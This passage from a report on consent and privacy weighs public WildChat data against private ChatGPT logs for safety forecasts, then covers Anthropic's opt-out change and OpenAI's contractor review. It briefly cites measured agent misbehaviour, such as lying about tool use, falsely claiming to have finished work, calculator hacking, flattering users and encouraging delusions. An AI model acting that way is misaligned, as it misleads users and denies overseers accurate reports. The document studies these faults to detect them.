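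This comes much closer to informed consent than a privacy policy does, because the second message stated the most important consequence in one sentence. Someone who refused lost access to a free chatbot but could still use others. The weak point is that nobody can withdraw a conversation once other people have downloaded the dataset.

Between April 2023 and May 2024, Zhao and colleagues collected the 1,039,785 conversations in WildChat, which span 68 languages and come from 204,736 internet addresses. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and published each user's country, state and a scrambled version of the address. Outsiders use WildChat for safety research. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, for instance, is a 2026 study of 100,000 of its transcripts. The recorded answers come from old models, but researchers can replay the users' messages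 to a new model and study its answers instead.

Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last answer. They compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%, so a developer could not rely on them to choose between two models.

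Outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning, which often shows whether a false statement was deliberate. Without that reasoning, the average error across kinds of misalignment rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although the difference was not statistically significant.

### What the difference means for a release

Suppose the current model gives 10 harmful answers per 100,000, and a simulation forecasts 20 for its successor. If the forecast came from private conversations and is wrong by the average factor of 1.75, the true rate could be as low as 11 or as high as 35, so the company can be fairly confident that the new model is worse. If it came from WildChat and is wrong by a factor of 2.44, the true rate could be as low as 8 or as high as 49, so the new model might be slightly better than the current one or almost five times worse.

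Suppose the company refuses to release any model that gives more than 40 harmful answers per 100,000. Allowing for an average error in the private forecast, the model would still be within the limit, but allowing for one in the WildChat forecast, it might not be. Either forecast would lead the company to release the model if the limit were 100 and to withhold it if the limit were 5. The extra accuracy affects the decision only when the forecast is fairly close to the limit. Some errors will be much larger than these averages.

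A company that used only WildChat could compensate by setting a stricter limit. The average error is about 1.4 times larger than with private conversations, so lowering the limit from 40 to about 29 would give roughly the same protection against an average-sized underestimate. The company would then hold back some models that were safe enough. Part of the benefit of using private conversations is therefore fewer unnecessary delays, which helps the company more than it protects the public. A stricter limit doesn't work when WildChat misses a problem almost entirely.

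### Where WildChat fails

In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) made a similar comparison with five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Their figures differ from the paper's because they covered more models. They found that 95% of the forecasts based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 also appeared in the WildChat tests, at a rate similar to the real one.

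The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. These include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. The average error was about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Since 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the true rate, a few enormous misses probably account for most of that average. The true rates also came from ChatGPT, where agent work is much less common than in Codex, so forecasts from WildChat might be even worse for a coding agent.

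WildChat contains little that resembles such work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting. A newer version of the dataset runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, reports that the later months contain huge spikes of activity that did not look like conversation. The study excluded most of this activity by using only data from before September 2024.

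To test agents, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used about 120,000 tasks that the company's own employees had given to Codex. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so a second model simulated the tools. It had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, and records of earlier tool responses. Another model then tried to tell the real continuation of each task from the simulated one. It picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

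Employees' tasks could therefore replace some of the customer data used to test agents. These tasks are unlikely to contain anything as sensitive as a conversation about suicide, but employees may find it hard to refuse their employer. OpenAI's staff also use coding agents differently from, say, a shopkeeper who wants to build a website.

### Personal details and other people

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined about 5,000 English conversations from WildChat. Zhao and colleagues had already run software to remove personal details, but a different program still found some in over 70% of the queries. Almost 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive subject that such programs don't look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

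The first figure is less serious than it sounds, because it includes the names of organisations and of characters in stories, and the program sometimes mistook computer code for personal information. But the researchers also found a real passport number, and many of the email and street addresses belonged to real people.

Some of the details concern people other than the user. One user pasted in notes for a recommendation letter, including the student's university, courses and a mark. Another shared the terms of a business deal and the name of the man who had agreed to them. A third complained about a video his girlfriend had posted. None of the people described saw WildChat's consent screens, and the users could not consent for them.

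Private logs also include people who never agreed to appear in them, such as Marta's patient. But OpenAI doesn't publish its logs, while anyone can download WildChat, so WildChat's users are more exposed even though they gave better permission. A developer could avoid this exposure by asking people for permission to replay their conversations internally, since it wouldn't need to publish them.

WildChat's users are also unusual. Many probably work in computing, since that is who visits Hugging Face, and others followed links from Reddit. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged more than 10% of users' messages as toxic, and most of these were sexual. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some people used the service to hide what they were doing or avoid a ban by OpenAI.

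This complicates the worry that requiring consent would lose the most sensitive conversations. An anonymous service seems to have attracted people with sexual requests, though it may have put off others, such as those who want a chatbot to remember them from day to day. Researchers can't assume that volunteers are always more ordinary than other users.

### Paying people for their chat histories

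ChatGPT lets users download all their past conversations, so researchers can pay people for a copy. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, used their right of access under EU data law to get their histories and donated 138,000 conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

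The largest of these collections is in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026), which studied 2,626 Americans whom a data company had paid for their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. The histories contained over 1.1 million messages from July to October 2025, which the researchers divided by topic into about 395,000 conversations. OpenAI's simulation used about 200,000 conversations from each of three of its four models. The two kinds of conversation aren't quite comparable, but paid donation can clearly produce recent data on a similar scale.

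Donated histories also avoid some of WildChat's faults. They come from people's ordinary accounts, so nobody wrote the conversations to share them. Researchers also don't have to publish the text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) describes software that removes names and contact details before anything leaves the donor's device. The collected text stays private because several years of someone's life events can identify them even without a name, but academics can apply to use part of the collection if they agree not to identify anyone.

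Donors may find it hard to withdraw their conversations later. *How People Use ChatGPT* lets them withdraw, but the consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, the study of students' ChatGPT use, warned that the researchers could not delete a donated history on request because they kept no record of whose it was. To allow withdrawal, researchers have to keep some link between the data and the donor, which makes the data less anonymous.

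The main difficulty is recruiting participants who represent users in general. *Bowling with ChatGPT* accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on 2,884 participants, of whom 767 finished an earlier study and donated their histories. When the researchers invited those 767 back, 425 of them, about 15% of the original group, supplied the further records needed. The researchers call this final group a "multiply selected cohort". Its members were experienced survey workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and they may differ from other users in ways that matter for safety.

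For rare harms, the number of people matters more than the number of conversations. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in a state that leads the model to encourage a delusion. A group of 300 donors would have about a 74% chance of containing no such person, however many conversations each donor gave. A group of 2,626 would contain two or three, so the developer would be judging its model by how it treated those few people, even if each gave hundreds of conversations.

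A large developer should be able to afford to recruit more donors. At $50 each, 20,000 donors would cost $1 million and include about 20 people in that state, if such people were as willing as everyone else to take part. They would probably be less willing to share their most intimate conversations. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains months of messages between people and an AI companion, published with the users' consent, but it covers only ten people, and two of them account for 73% of the messages. The researchers also rewrote every message to protect the users, so a model tested on these conversations would not be answering the users' own words.

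### Are private conversations necessary?

For ordinary faults in short chats, the WildChat results suggest that private conversations are useful but not essential. WildChat was two to three years out of date and drew an odd group of users, and its average error was still only about 1.4 times as large. A recent collection from a broader group would probably do better, though nobody has shown this. The case for private conversations is stronger for rare harms, which need an enormous number of users, and for agents, where no good public collection exists. (European law also asks whether using personal data is necessary, but as a legal test with its own conditions.)

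Developers also need real conversations after a release to check whether their simulations' forecasts were right. These could come from a panel of users who had agreed to let the developer examine their conversations as they happened. Because volunteers may differ from other users, the developer would have to compare the panel with users who had not agreed, but it could do so occasionally and use the panel for everything else.

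Only OpenAI could compare WildChat with ChatGPT's conversations, because nobody else has them. Outsiders can repeat the WildChat half of the study, but they can't check the true rates. They also can't tell whether WildChat works as well for Claude or Gemini, since its users were talking to OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank models from four developers. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, an auditing tool built by Anthropic, for the 11 models that appeared in both. However, an OpenAI model did the grading, and agreement between two tests doesn't show that either predicts what happens in public use.

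Sheahan and Carroll ask other developers to test public collections of conversations given with consent against their own private data. A developer that did so would give outsiders a tool for checking its models, but would weaken its own case for using conversations without asking users. Independent assessors could make the comparison instead, without any conversation leaving the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR and three other organisations evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises.

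## Anthropic's 2025 change of terms: from opting in to opting out

OpenAI ran its simulations only on conversations from users whose settings let it train on what they wrote. It turns that setting on by default, so most of those users had probably never made a decision about it. Anthropic used to train on consumers' conversations only if they had explicitly agreed. In autumn 2025 it switched to training on them unless users opted out. Existing users had to answer a pop-up about the change, so this case shows how far a well-publicised opt-out can serve as consent.

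### The new terms and the pop-up

Anthropic set out the new terms on 28 August in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). They applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, and to the programming tool Claude Code when used from those accounts. Anthropic would keep a user's conversations for five years if she allowed training, and for 30 days, as before, if she refused. It would also keep her feedback on Claude's answers for five years.

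The change did not apply to customers on commercial terms. These included companies using Claude for Work, government bodies, universities using Claude for Education, and developers using the API, either directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

The news report *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* describes the pop-up that told existing users of the change. It had the heading "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies" in large letters and a big black "Accept" button. A switch below the button, in smaller print and set to "On" by default, allowed Anthropic to train on the user's chats and coding sessions. Users could select "Not now" to put off the decision until a deadline, which the press first reported as 28 September and Anthropic's announcement now gives as 8 October. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New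 users chose when they signed up.

The new terms covered old conversations only if the user resumed them. Suppose Marta Kowal, the fictional dialysis nurse, had told Claude about her mistake in July and returned to the same conversation in November with another question. If her switch was on, Anthropic could have trained on what she wrote in July, because it may use the entire conversation.

The update changed what happened to users who didn't make a choice. Anthropic described it as "giving users the choice", but they already had one. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of six developers' privacy policies, records that Anthropic's earlier policy allowed training only if the user had "explicitly opted in".

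### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said it wanted the conversations to improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and to make its systems for detecting scams and other abuse more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

The safety reason is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic can use some conversations for this purpose without the new permission. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when its safety classifiers flag a conversation, the company may use the text to improve its detection models, enforce its rules or "advance our safety research", even if the user has switched training off. Flagged conversations include harmless ones flagged by mistake, such as the CVs and Dungeons & Dragons games found using Clio. Anthropic can therefore train its filters not to flag such conversations without asking users for permission.

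Ordinary conversations can help Anthropic find abuse that its filters missed. But a careful scammer can opt out of training as easily as anyone else, and Anthropic already uses Clio to look for such abuse.

In its announcement, Anthropic promised to "improve model safety" but explained this only in terms of better filters. Ordinary conversations would probably help more with Claude's own misconduct, such as confirming users' delusions, which filters for abusive users are not designed to catch.

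### Whether it was consent

Users had to accept the new terms to keep using Claude, but they could switch off training on their chats without losing any features. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), a comparison of five chatbots, the law professor Theodore Christakis found that users of Google's Gemini give up more when they refuse. To keep their chats out of training, they have to turn off the setting that also saves their chat history, so they can't easily pick up an earlier conversation.

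It is less clear that Claude's users knew what they were agreeing to. Someone who clicked "Accept" without noticing the switch agreed to training as well as the new terms, and Anthropic can't distinguish her from someone who read the small print and wanted to help. Anthropic could have shown two buttons of equal size, one allowing training and one refusing it. The choice about training also determined whether Anthropic stored conversations for 30 days or five years, and Christakis doubts that every user saw the connection.

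The permission was not specific either. One switch covers training both a better programming assistant and a better scam detector, so a user can't allow only the scam detector. She also can't allow training while limiting storage to 30 days. She can delete individual conversations, which Anthropic then leaves out of future training. Christakis recommends separate controls for training, analytics and safety, and a retention period that doesn't depend on the choice about training.

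Users can change their choice at any time. If they switch training off, Anthropic stops training on their new conversations and leaves their stored ones out of later training runs. It can't remove the stored conversations from a model it has already trained or from a training run that has begun.

How much this matters depends on whether a model could repeat what she wrote. Anthropic says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it separates conversations from users' account details before using them, and filters or obscures sensitive data. But models memorise some text. Christakis describes an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Yale in which Google's Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book. Private conversations are harder to extract because an attacker usually doesn't know how they begin, and Christakis found few documented cases of a mainstream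 chatbot leaking one. The risk is probably small for most users, but they have to trust that Anthropic's filtering works.

Users who read the pop-up and made a decision therefore gave real agreement, while the rest only clicked a button. There seems to be no published figure for how many Claude users refused, or how many users of any major chatbot have switched training off. King and colleagues point out that most people keep default settings, particularly when they can't see the effect of a setting.

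Without the opt-out rate, nobody outside the company can tell how well the default matches users' wishes. Suppose 70 of every 100 users would refuse if asked directly, but only 10 of them change the setting. The company would then train on the conversations of 90 people, two thirds of whom would have said no. Anthropic's pop-up should have led to more refusals than a setting users have to look for. Developers could publish the rate without revealing anything about individuals. They could also show a random group of users the switch set to "Off" and report how many turned it on, which would measure how much of the apparent agreement came from the default.

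### How other developers ask

With Anthropic's change, all six developers in the Stanford study (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. King and colleagues read 28 policies and help pages, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They relied on a notice in Amazon's chatbot because the company's written privacy policies did not mention AI training. They found no clear way to opt out at Amazon or Meta.

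Developers usually treated business customers better than consumers. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on organisations' data unless they opt in. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying organisations get privacy by default and consumers have to ask for it, if they can. OpenAI's policy also shows that developers can offer a product with opt-in consent when their customers have enough bargaining power to demand it.

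OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues call this "guiltshaming" because it makes refusal seem selfish. That is a little harsh, since training on real conversations may well improve the model for other people. But the label mentions only the benefit, and users have to look elsewhere for the drawbacks. The researchers had to read six documents to piece together what OpenAI does with a chat. They recommend that lawmakers require developers to get opt-in consent before training on conversations.

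Christakis examined ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and xAI's Grok as they stood in February 2026. All five developers trained on consumers' chats or reserved the right to, though DeepSeek's default setting and opt-out steps were unclear. He considers Claude's opt-out one of the more visible, because Anthropic shows users the choice when they sign up.

Christakis also found that rating an answer can override an opt-out. If a ChatGPT user has opted out of training but later gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, as its *Data Controls FAQ* confirms. Grok works the same way. He does not include Claude, but it probably works this way too, since Anthropic's help page lists material that users provide through the feedback buttons as a separate source of training data.

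When a person clicks thumbs down, the developer often can't understand the fault she is reporting without reading the conversation that led up to it. But she may think she is rating one sentence, and the conversation may contain an hour of private details. Grok's warning appears on a help page, not beside the switch that users turn off. A warning next to the thumbs-down button, with the option to send only the last answer, would fix most of this problem.

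### What an opt-out leaves running

These settings control whether conversations are used for training. They barely address research, and they don't stop several other uses. The table draws on the developers' current help pages for Claude and ChatGPT, and on Christakis's findings for the others.

| | What the opt-out stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Training on new chats, and on stored ones in later runs | Safety research and training of safety models on flagged chats; aggregate study with Clio; training on chats sent as feedback |
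| ChatGPT | Training on new chats | Staff access for incidents, support and legal matters; research on aggregated or de-identified data; training on chats sent as feedback |
| Gemini | Use of future chats to improve Google's models | Storage for up to 72 hours for safety; use of chats sent as feedback |
| Grok | Training on the user's chats | Training on chats sent as feedback |
| DeepSeek | Training, according to its policy | Not clearly explained |

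OpenAI's entry draws on the privacy policy that King and colleagues quote and on OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, which also states that the company logs every time staff access users' content. Grok's opt-out may be weaker than it looks. Since January 2026, the social network X, where many people use Grok, has claimed in its terms a licence to use their prompts and Grok's answers for any purpose, including training.

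Most developers also offer a private mode for single conversations. Anthropic doesn't train on incognito chats, even when a user has allowed training, according to its *Claude data privacy FAQ*. A user can therefore share her programming questions but not her questions about a divorce, if she remembers to switch modes first.

The exception for flagged conversations matters most to people who discuss sensitive subjects. Opting out works fully for someone who asks Claude about recipes, but if a classifier flags a message about self-harm, Anthropic can still use that conversation for safety research. Developers have a strong reason to study such conversations, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's work on users in crisis showed, but the opt-out switch carries no warning about the exception. Anthropic can also keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according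 to the *Claude privacy settings guide* from DeleteMe, a privacy company.

Users also cannot tell from the setting which safety studies include them, since OpenAI's deployment simulations excluded people who had opted out of training and some of Anthropic's Clio studies apparently did not. A separate switch for research would make this clear without hindering investigations of abuse.

### The US regulator on quiet changes

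No general federal privacy law in the United States prevents a company from changing its terms in this way, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In February 2024 the FTC warned that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. It cited its case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, which had changed its privacy policy to let it share customers' data without telling them or getting their consent.

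Anthropic made the change openly and, for the most part, did not apply it retroactively. It told existing users directly and exempted old conversations unless users resumed them. Resumed conversations are the doubtful case because people wrote the earlier messages under a stricter promise, although Anthropic announced this rule in advance.

The 2024 warning was guidance issued under earlier FTC leadership, and it is uncertain how much weight it still carries. At least three AI-related posts from that period have since disappeared from the agency's website, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. But the agency still takes broken promises seriously. In March 2026 it reached a proposed settlement with the dating service OkCupid, which had allegedly given another company users' personal information after promising to protect it. The head of the agency's consumer protection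 bureau said that "the FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make", according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026).

The recipient, Clarifai, had trained facial-recognition models on users' photos. The settlement bars OkCupid and its parent company for 20 years from misrepresenting their data practices. It includes no fine because the FTC can't impose one for a first violation of this kind, as The Next Web explains in *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. King and colleagues list three earlier cases in which the agency went further and made companies delete both the personal data they had misused and the algorithms they had built with it. Losing a model could be far worse for an AI developer than a fine, but at the time of King and colleagues' study, the FTC had not acted against any large chatbot developer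 over privacy.

The FTC's approach of enforcing companies' promises has the side effect of rewarding vague policies, which are the hardest for users to consent to. Anthropic's old policy was strict and clear, so any retreat from it was easy to notice. But a company that has always reserved the right to use conversations "to improve our services" can start a new kind of study without breaking any promise.

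### What users say they accept

The evidence on users' attitudes is thin. Christakis cites a Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 American adults, published in January 2024, in which 45% thought companies should never store the health information people give to chatbots, and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training. He also cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. If those figures still hold, a default that allows training is the opposite of what most people want for their health questions, and many of them don't know enough to change it.

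Those surveys did not cover safety research, but Tran and colleagues' scenario study did, and it found that the purpose had no detectable effect on how appropriate respondents rated the research. On a 100-point scale, they rated studying AI's risks 0.4 points above improving users' experience with AI, which they rated 0.4 points above training future models. Allowing for the margin of error, describing the purpose as safety could have raised the rating by about 2.5 points at most.

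Respondents also rated how much each use would concern them. Leaving personal details in the text raised concern by 2.3 points, and collecting conversations without telling people raised it by 2.4. A developer would therefore reassure users more by removing personal details and telling people what it is doing than by stressing that its purpose is safety.

The survey is an imperfect guide to Anthropic's change. The researchers recruited people who used ChatGPT at least monthly, and the sample had a higher share of men, Democrats and graduates than the American population. The scenarios also described research on "the risks of AI to society", which may sound remote. Respondents might have been more generous towards a study of whether ChatGPT gives suicidal people bad advice.

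Respondents were also fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers, with an average rating of 63 out of 100. Their average for the scenarios, in which somebody else received the conversations, was 38. They seem to have been more comfortable when they benefited directly. Safety research mostly benefits other people, so a developer can't assume that users who enjoy personalised answers have also accepted the use of their conversations for safety research.

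### Children

King and colleagues point out that minors can't legally consent to training on their conversations, yet four of the six developers appeared to train on some minors' conversations. Anthropic accepts only adults but did not verify users' ages when they created accounts. Microsoft did not train on chats from users it knew to be under 18, and Google did so only if teenagers opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and did not say that they treated them differently from adults. According to its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI now lets parents control the training setting if they have linked their account to their teenager's.

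On 13 October 2026, a Hawaii mother of two children, aged 12 and 16, filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in a federal court in California. The complaint alleges that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of children and trained its models on that data without valid parental consent. It also alleges that a child can open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue", and that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), the source of these details, noted that no court had ruled on the claims.

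The next day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, mainly over its claims that its products are safe. They also allege that it used children's data without proper consent and did too little to identify which users were children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

If a court held that the terms don't bind minors, OpenAI would find it hard to treat a child's unchanged setting as consent. That could also affect safety research, since developers need to know how their models treat teenagers who are being bullied or are thinking of suicide. Parental consent would be a firmer basis for studying these conversations, but a study that required it would probably miss many teenagers who use a chatbot because they don't want their parents to know about their problems.

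## Project Lily: contractors reading ChatGPT conversations

ChatGPT's training switch, labelled "Improve the model for everyone", also affects whether people may read a user's conversations, although the label doesn't mention this. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the chatbot's answers. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts, which included sensitive personal information. Someone who works with the prompts told him that users probably had no idea a contractor was analysing what they wrote.

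The contractors don't see usernames. But Constantin (2026) adds in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user above the prompt. The summary can reveal earlier uses of the chatbot and hint at the user's location. If Marta Kowal, the fictional dialysis nurse, had asked ChatGPT about her mistake, the summary might have shown a contractor which state she lived in and that she was planning a divorce, even if she had mentioned neither in that conversation.

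Contractors read only a small fraction of ChatGPT conversations. If 500 contractors each read 20 a day, they would read two million in 200 working days. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, and even if each had only one conversation a week, the contractors would read about one in 18,000 over that period. The main objection to the project is that users didn't know about it, and that some would have written differently if they had.

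### Four answers and a score

Miranda (2026), writing for the Spanish technology site Hipertextual, describes the task in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas*. The contractor first reads the user's prompt and briefly summarizes what the person seems to want. For each of four answers to the prompt, the contractor then marks at least three passages, explains what is good or bad about them, and scores the answer from 1 (unusable) to 7 (could hardly be better).

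Writing the summary first presumably makes contractors think about the user's aim before the answers can influence them. OpenAI can use the marked passages to see why an answer scored badly, which it couldn't learn from the score alone.

OpenAI's guidance covers some matters that are much more serious than others. One fault it lists is using too many emojis where they don't suit the context. The documents Cox saw also show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. According to Miranda, ChatGPT should sound natural but avoid phrases that suggest it has had personal experiences.

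### Why "safety" is a poor basis for an exception

Flattery is a safety problem as well as an irritation. Cox cites lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that flattered users excessively, contributed to several suicides. A chatbot that claims to have feelings may also encourage emotional dependence, which OpenAI and MIT have studied.

Users' ratings are a bad way to correct this, because in Anthropic's study of disempowerment, people tended to approve of the conversations that risked misleading them. A contractor with written guidance has no stake in hearing that a user's business plan is brilliant, and is more likely to mark the praise as a fault. Project Lily therefore helps with alignment in a way that user ratings can't.

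A rule that let developers have people read conversations without asking, provided the purpose was safety, would be hard to apply to this project. For example, a woman asks ChatGPT whether she should leave her job to sell candles, and one answer calls her courageous, ignores her debts and contains six emojis. A contractor marks the praise and the emojis and gives the answer a 3. That score helps make the next model both safer and more pleasant to use, and nobody can say which part of the reading was for safety. OpenAI could fairly describe the project as safety work, even though a critic could just as fairly call it product development.

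An exception would work better if it depended on something users can observe. OpenAI already has one of this kind. Its Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak, support more sensitive work. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company may use what people write in Daybreak sessions to improve its models even if they have switched training off. OpenAI says this is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The switch still applies outside those sessions, so users can tell which conversations the exception covers.

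### What the Privacy Filter removes

OpenAI told 404 Media that it runs conversations through its Privacy Filter before contractors see them. The filter is a small language model that labels eight kinds of personal detail in a text: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Software can then replace each labelled passage with a placeholder. In OpenAI's example, a work email loses the names of both correspondents, a phone number, an email address, a file number and a launch date, but keeps the subject line and the rest of the message.

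On a standard set of test texts, the filter found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it flagged was personal. That is a strong result, but the chance of missing something rises with the number of details in a conversation. If conversations contained ten details each, and the filter had an independent 2% chance of missing each one, about 18% of those conversations would reach a contractor with at least one detail intact.

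The filter's performance also depends on the kind of text. On one specialised task, its combined score for finding details and avoiding false alarms rose from 54% to 96% after OpenAI trained it on examples from that field. OpenAI uses a specially trained version, which probably does better on ChatGPT conversations than the public one.

OpenAI (2026) describes the filter's failures in the model card, the technical description published with it. The filter can miss uncommon names, names that follow regional customs, and initials, and it may do worse in languages other than English. People whose names were rare in the training data may therefore get less protection than people with common names.

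Even a perfect version of the filter would leave much of Marta's story readable. None of its eight categories covers jobs or illnesses, and OpenAI designed it to keep context that isn't strongly tied to a person. It also doesn't check whether the remaining details together identify someone. OpenAI says the filter is "not an anonymization tool".

### What a model can infer without a name

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much people reveal even when they don't describe themselves. They paid ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories and state their age, gender and country. The donors gave informed consent, and an ethics board approved the study. About a third of the 1.24 million donated messages contained personal information, most often about work, education or habits.

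The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3, discard every message in which users stated something about themselves, such as their age, gender or religion. They then gave the same model the remaining messages of 1,057 users and asked it to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket. By their figures for each group, the model identified the right country for about 81% of users, compared with 43% for always giving the most common answer. It was only moderately better than that method on gender (76% compared with 66%) and age bracket (52% compared with 40%). When it got someone's country or gender right, it had typically settled on the answer within the first 5% of their messages.

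The users' countries may have been easier to guess than the result suggests. Most Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, which pointed to Brazil. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers removed the names of places and organisations or only counted them. If they left in a message about a bus in Lagos, Nigeria was easy to guess. The study therefore shows that deleting people's statements about themselves isn't enough, but it doesn't measure what would remain after OpenAI's filter.

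Many wrong guesses followed stereotypes. The model treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and fluent English as a sign that the user lived in the United States. It classed about half of the women as men and placed no one aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Someone who relies on its profile of a woman who writes software in Lahore may therefore be wrong about her.

Knowing a person's country and gender is far from knowing their name, which Zaman and Garimella did not try to find. A contractor also reads far less than a complete history, although the memory summary condenses earlier conversations and may state the location that Llama had to infer. To recognise a user, a contractor would usually have to know them already, which will seldom happen by chance with hundreds of contractors and hundreds of millions of users. Copying is the more realistic danger. Cox,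 a journalist investigating the practice, saw real prompts, so some text had already reached someone OpenAI had not authorised to read it. A contractor with worse motives could presumably have copied it too.

### Conversations that OpenAI can't call back

A user who learns of this can turn off "Improve the model for everyone", but OpenAI promises only that it will not train on her new conversations. To exclude her old ones, she would have to delete them.

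Deleting a chat can also leave a copy behind. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. To delete Marta's chats, the company looks up everything stored under her account. Once it has copied a conversation into a set for contractors and removed the account number, it can no longer find the copy that way, even though Marta would recognise the conversation immediately and her colleagues might too.

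Separating a user's conversation from her account protects her from a contractor who might want to look up the account, but it also means she can no longer withdraw the conversation. OpenAI could avoid this by giving each copy a random code and not letting contractors see the list that links codes to accounts. The data would be less anonymous while the list existed, so the company could destroy the list after, say, 90 days and tell users they have until then to withdraw. At present, users don't know when the separation happens, so they can't know how long they have.

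### OpenAI's reply and the lawsuit

Cox asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. According to Constantin, the company didn't answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. It also acknowledged that sensitive details can get past its filter.

In August 2026, OpenAI's help page on how it uses data to improve its models did not mention human readers. Miranda wrote in September that OpenAI, unlike Google and Anthropic, had never explicitly told users about them. Whether or not that was true at the time, OpenAI now tells users on its consumer data help page that authorised staff and outside service providers may access their conversations to improve its models, unless they have opted out. OpenAI says it trains the people who have access and binds its service providers to confidentiality.

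The same page asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review. That advice is hard to follow for someone who wants help with an illness or a violent husband.

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that this review covers users who have the relevant setting on, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers beforehand. Anthropic's pop-up had the training setting on by default, so these users may include people who never made a choice.

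Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI on 16 September, two days after the report. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent. No court appears to have ruled on these claims. The October suit over children's data concerns training instead. OpenAI can point to its opt-out and its help pages, but the plaintiffs can reply that a person who sees a setting about improving the model has no reason to look for a page about human readers.

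### When people should read conversations

Developers can't leave all of this work to models, because people have to check the models. The automated grader in Anthropic's disempowerment study often gave a slightly different rating from the person who checked it. A grader may also share the faults of the model it is grading, so a grader that tends to flatter might miss flattery. OpenAI recommends keeping human review when the Privacy Filter is used on medical, legal and financial text, where its mistakes do the most harm, although those are the conversations users would least like a stranger to see. Aggregated reports like Clio's don't remove the need for human checks, because researchers who see only clusters can't tell whether the labels are right.

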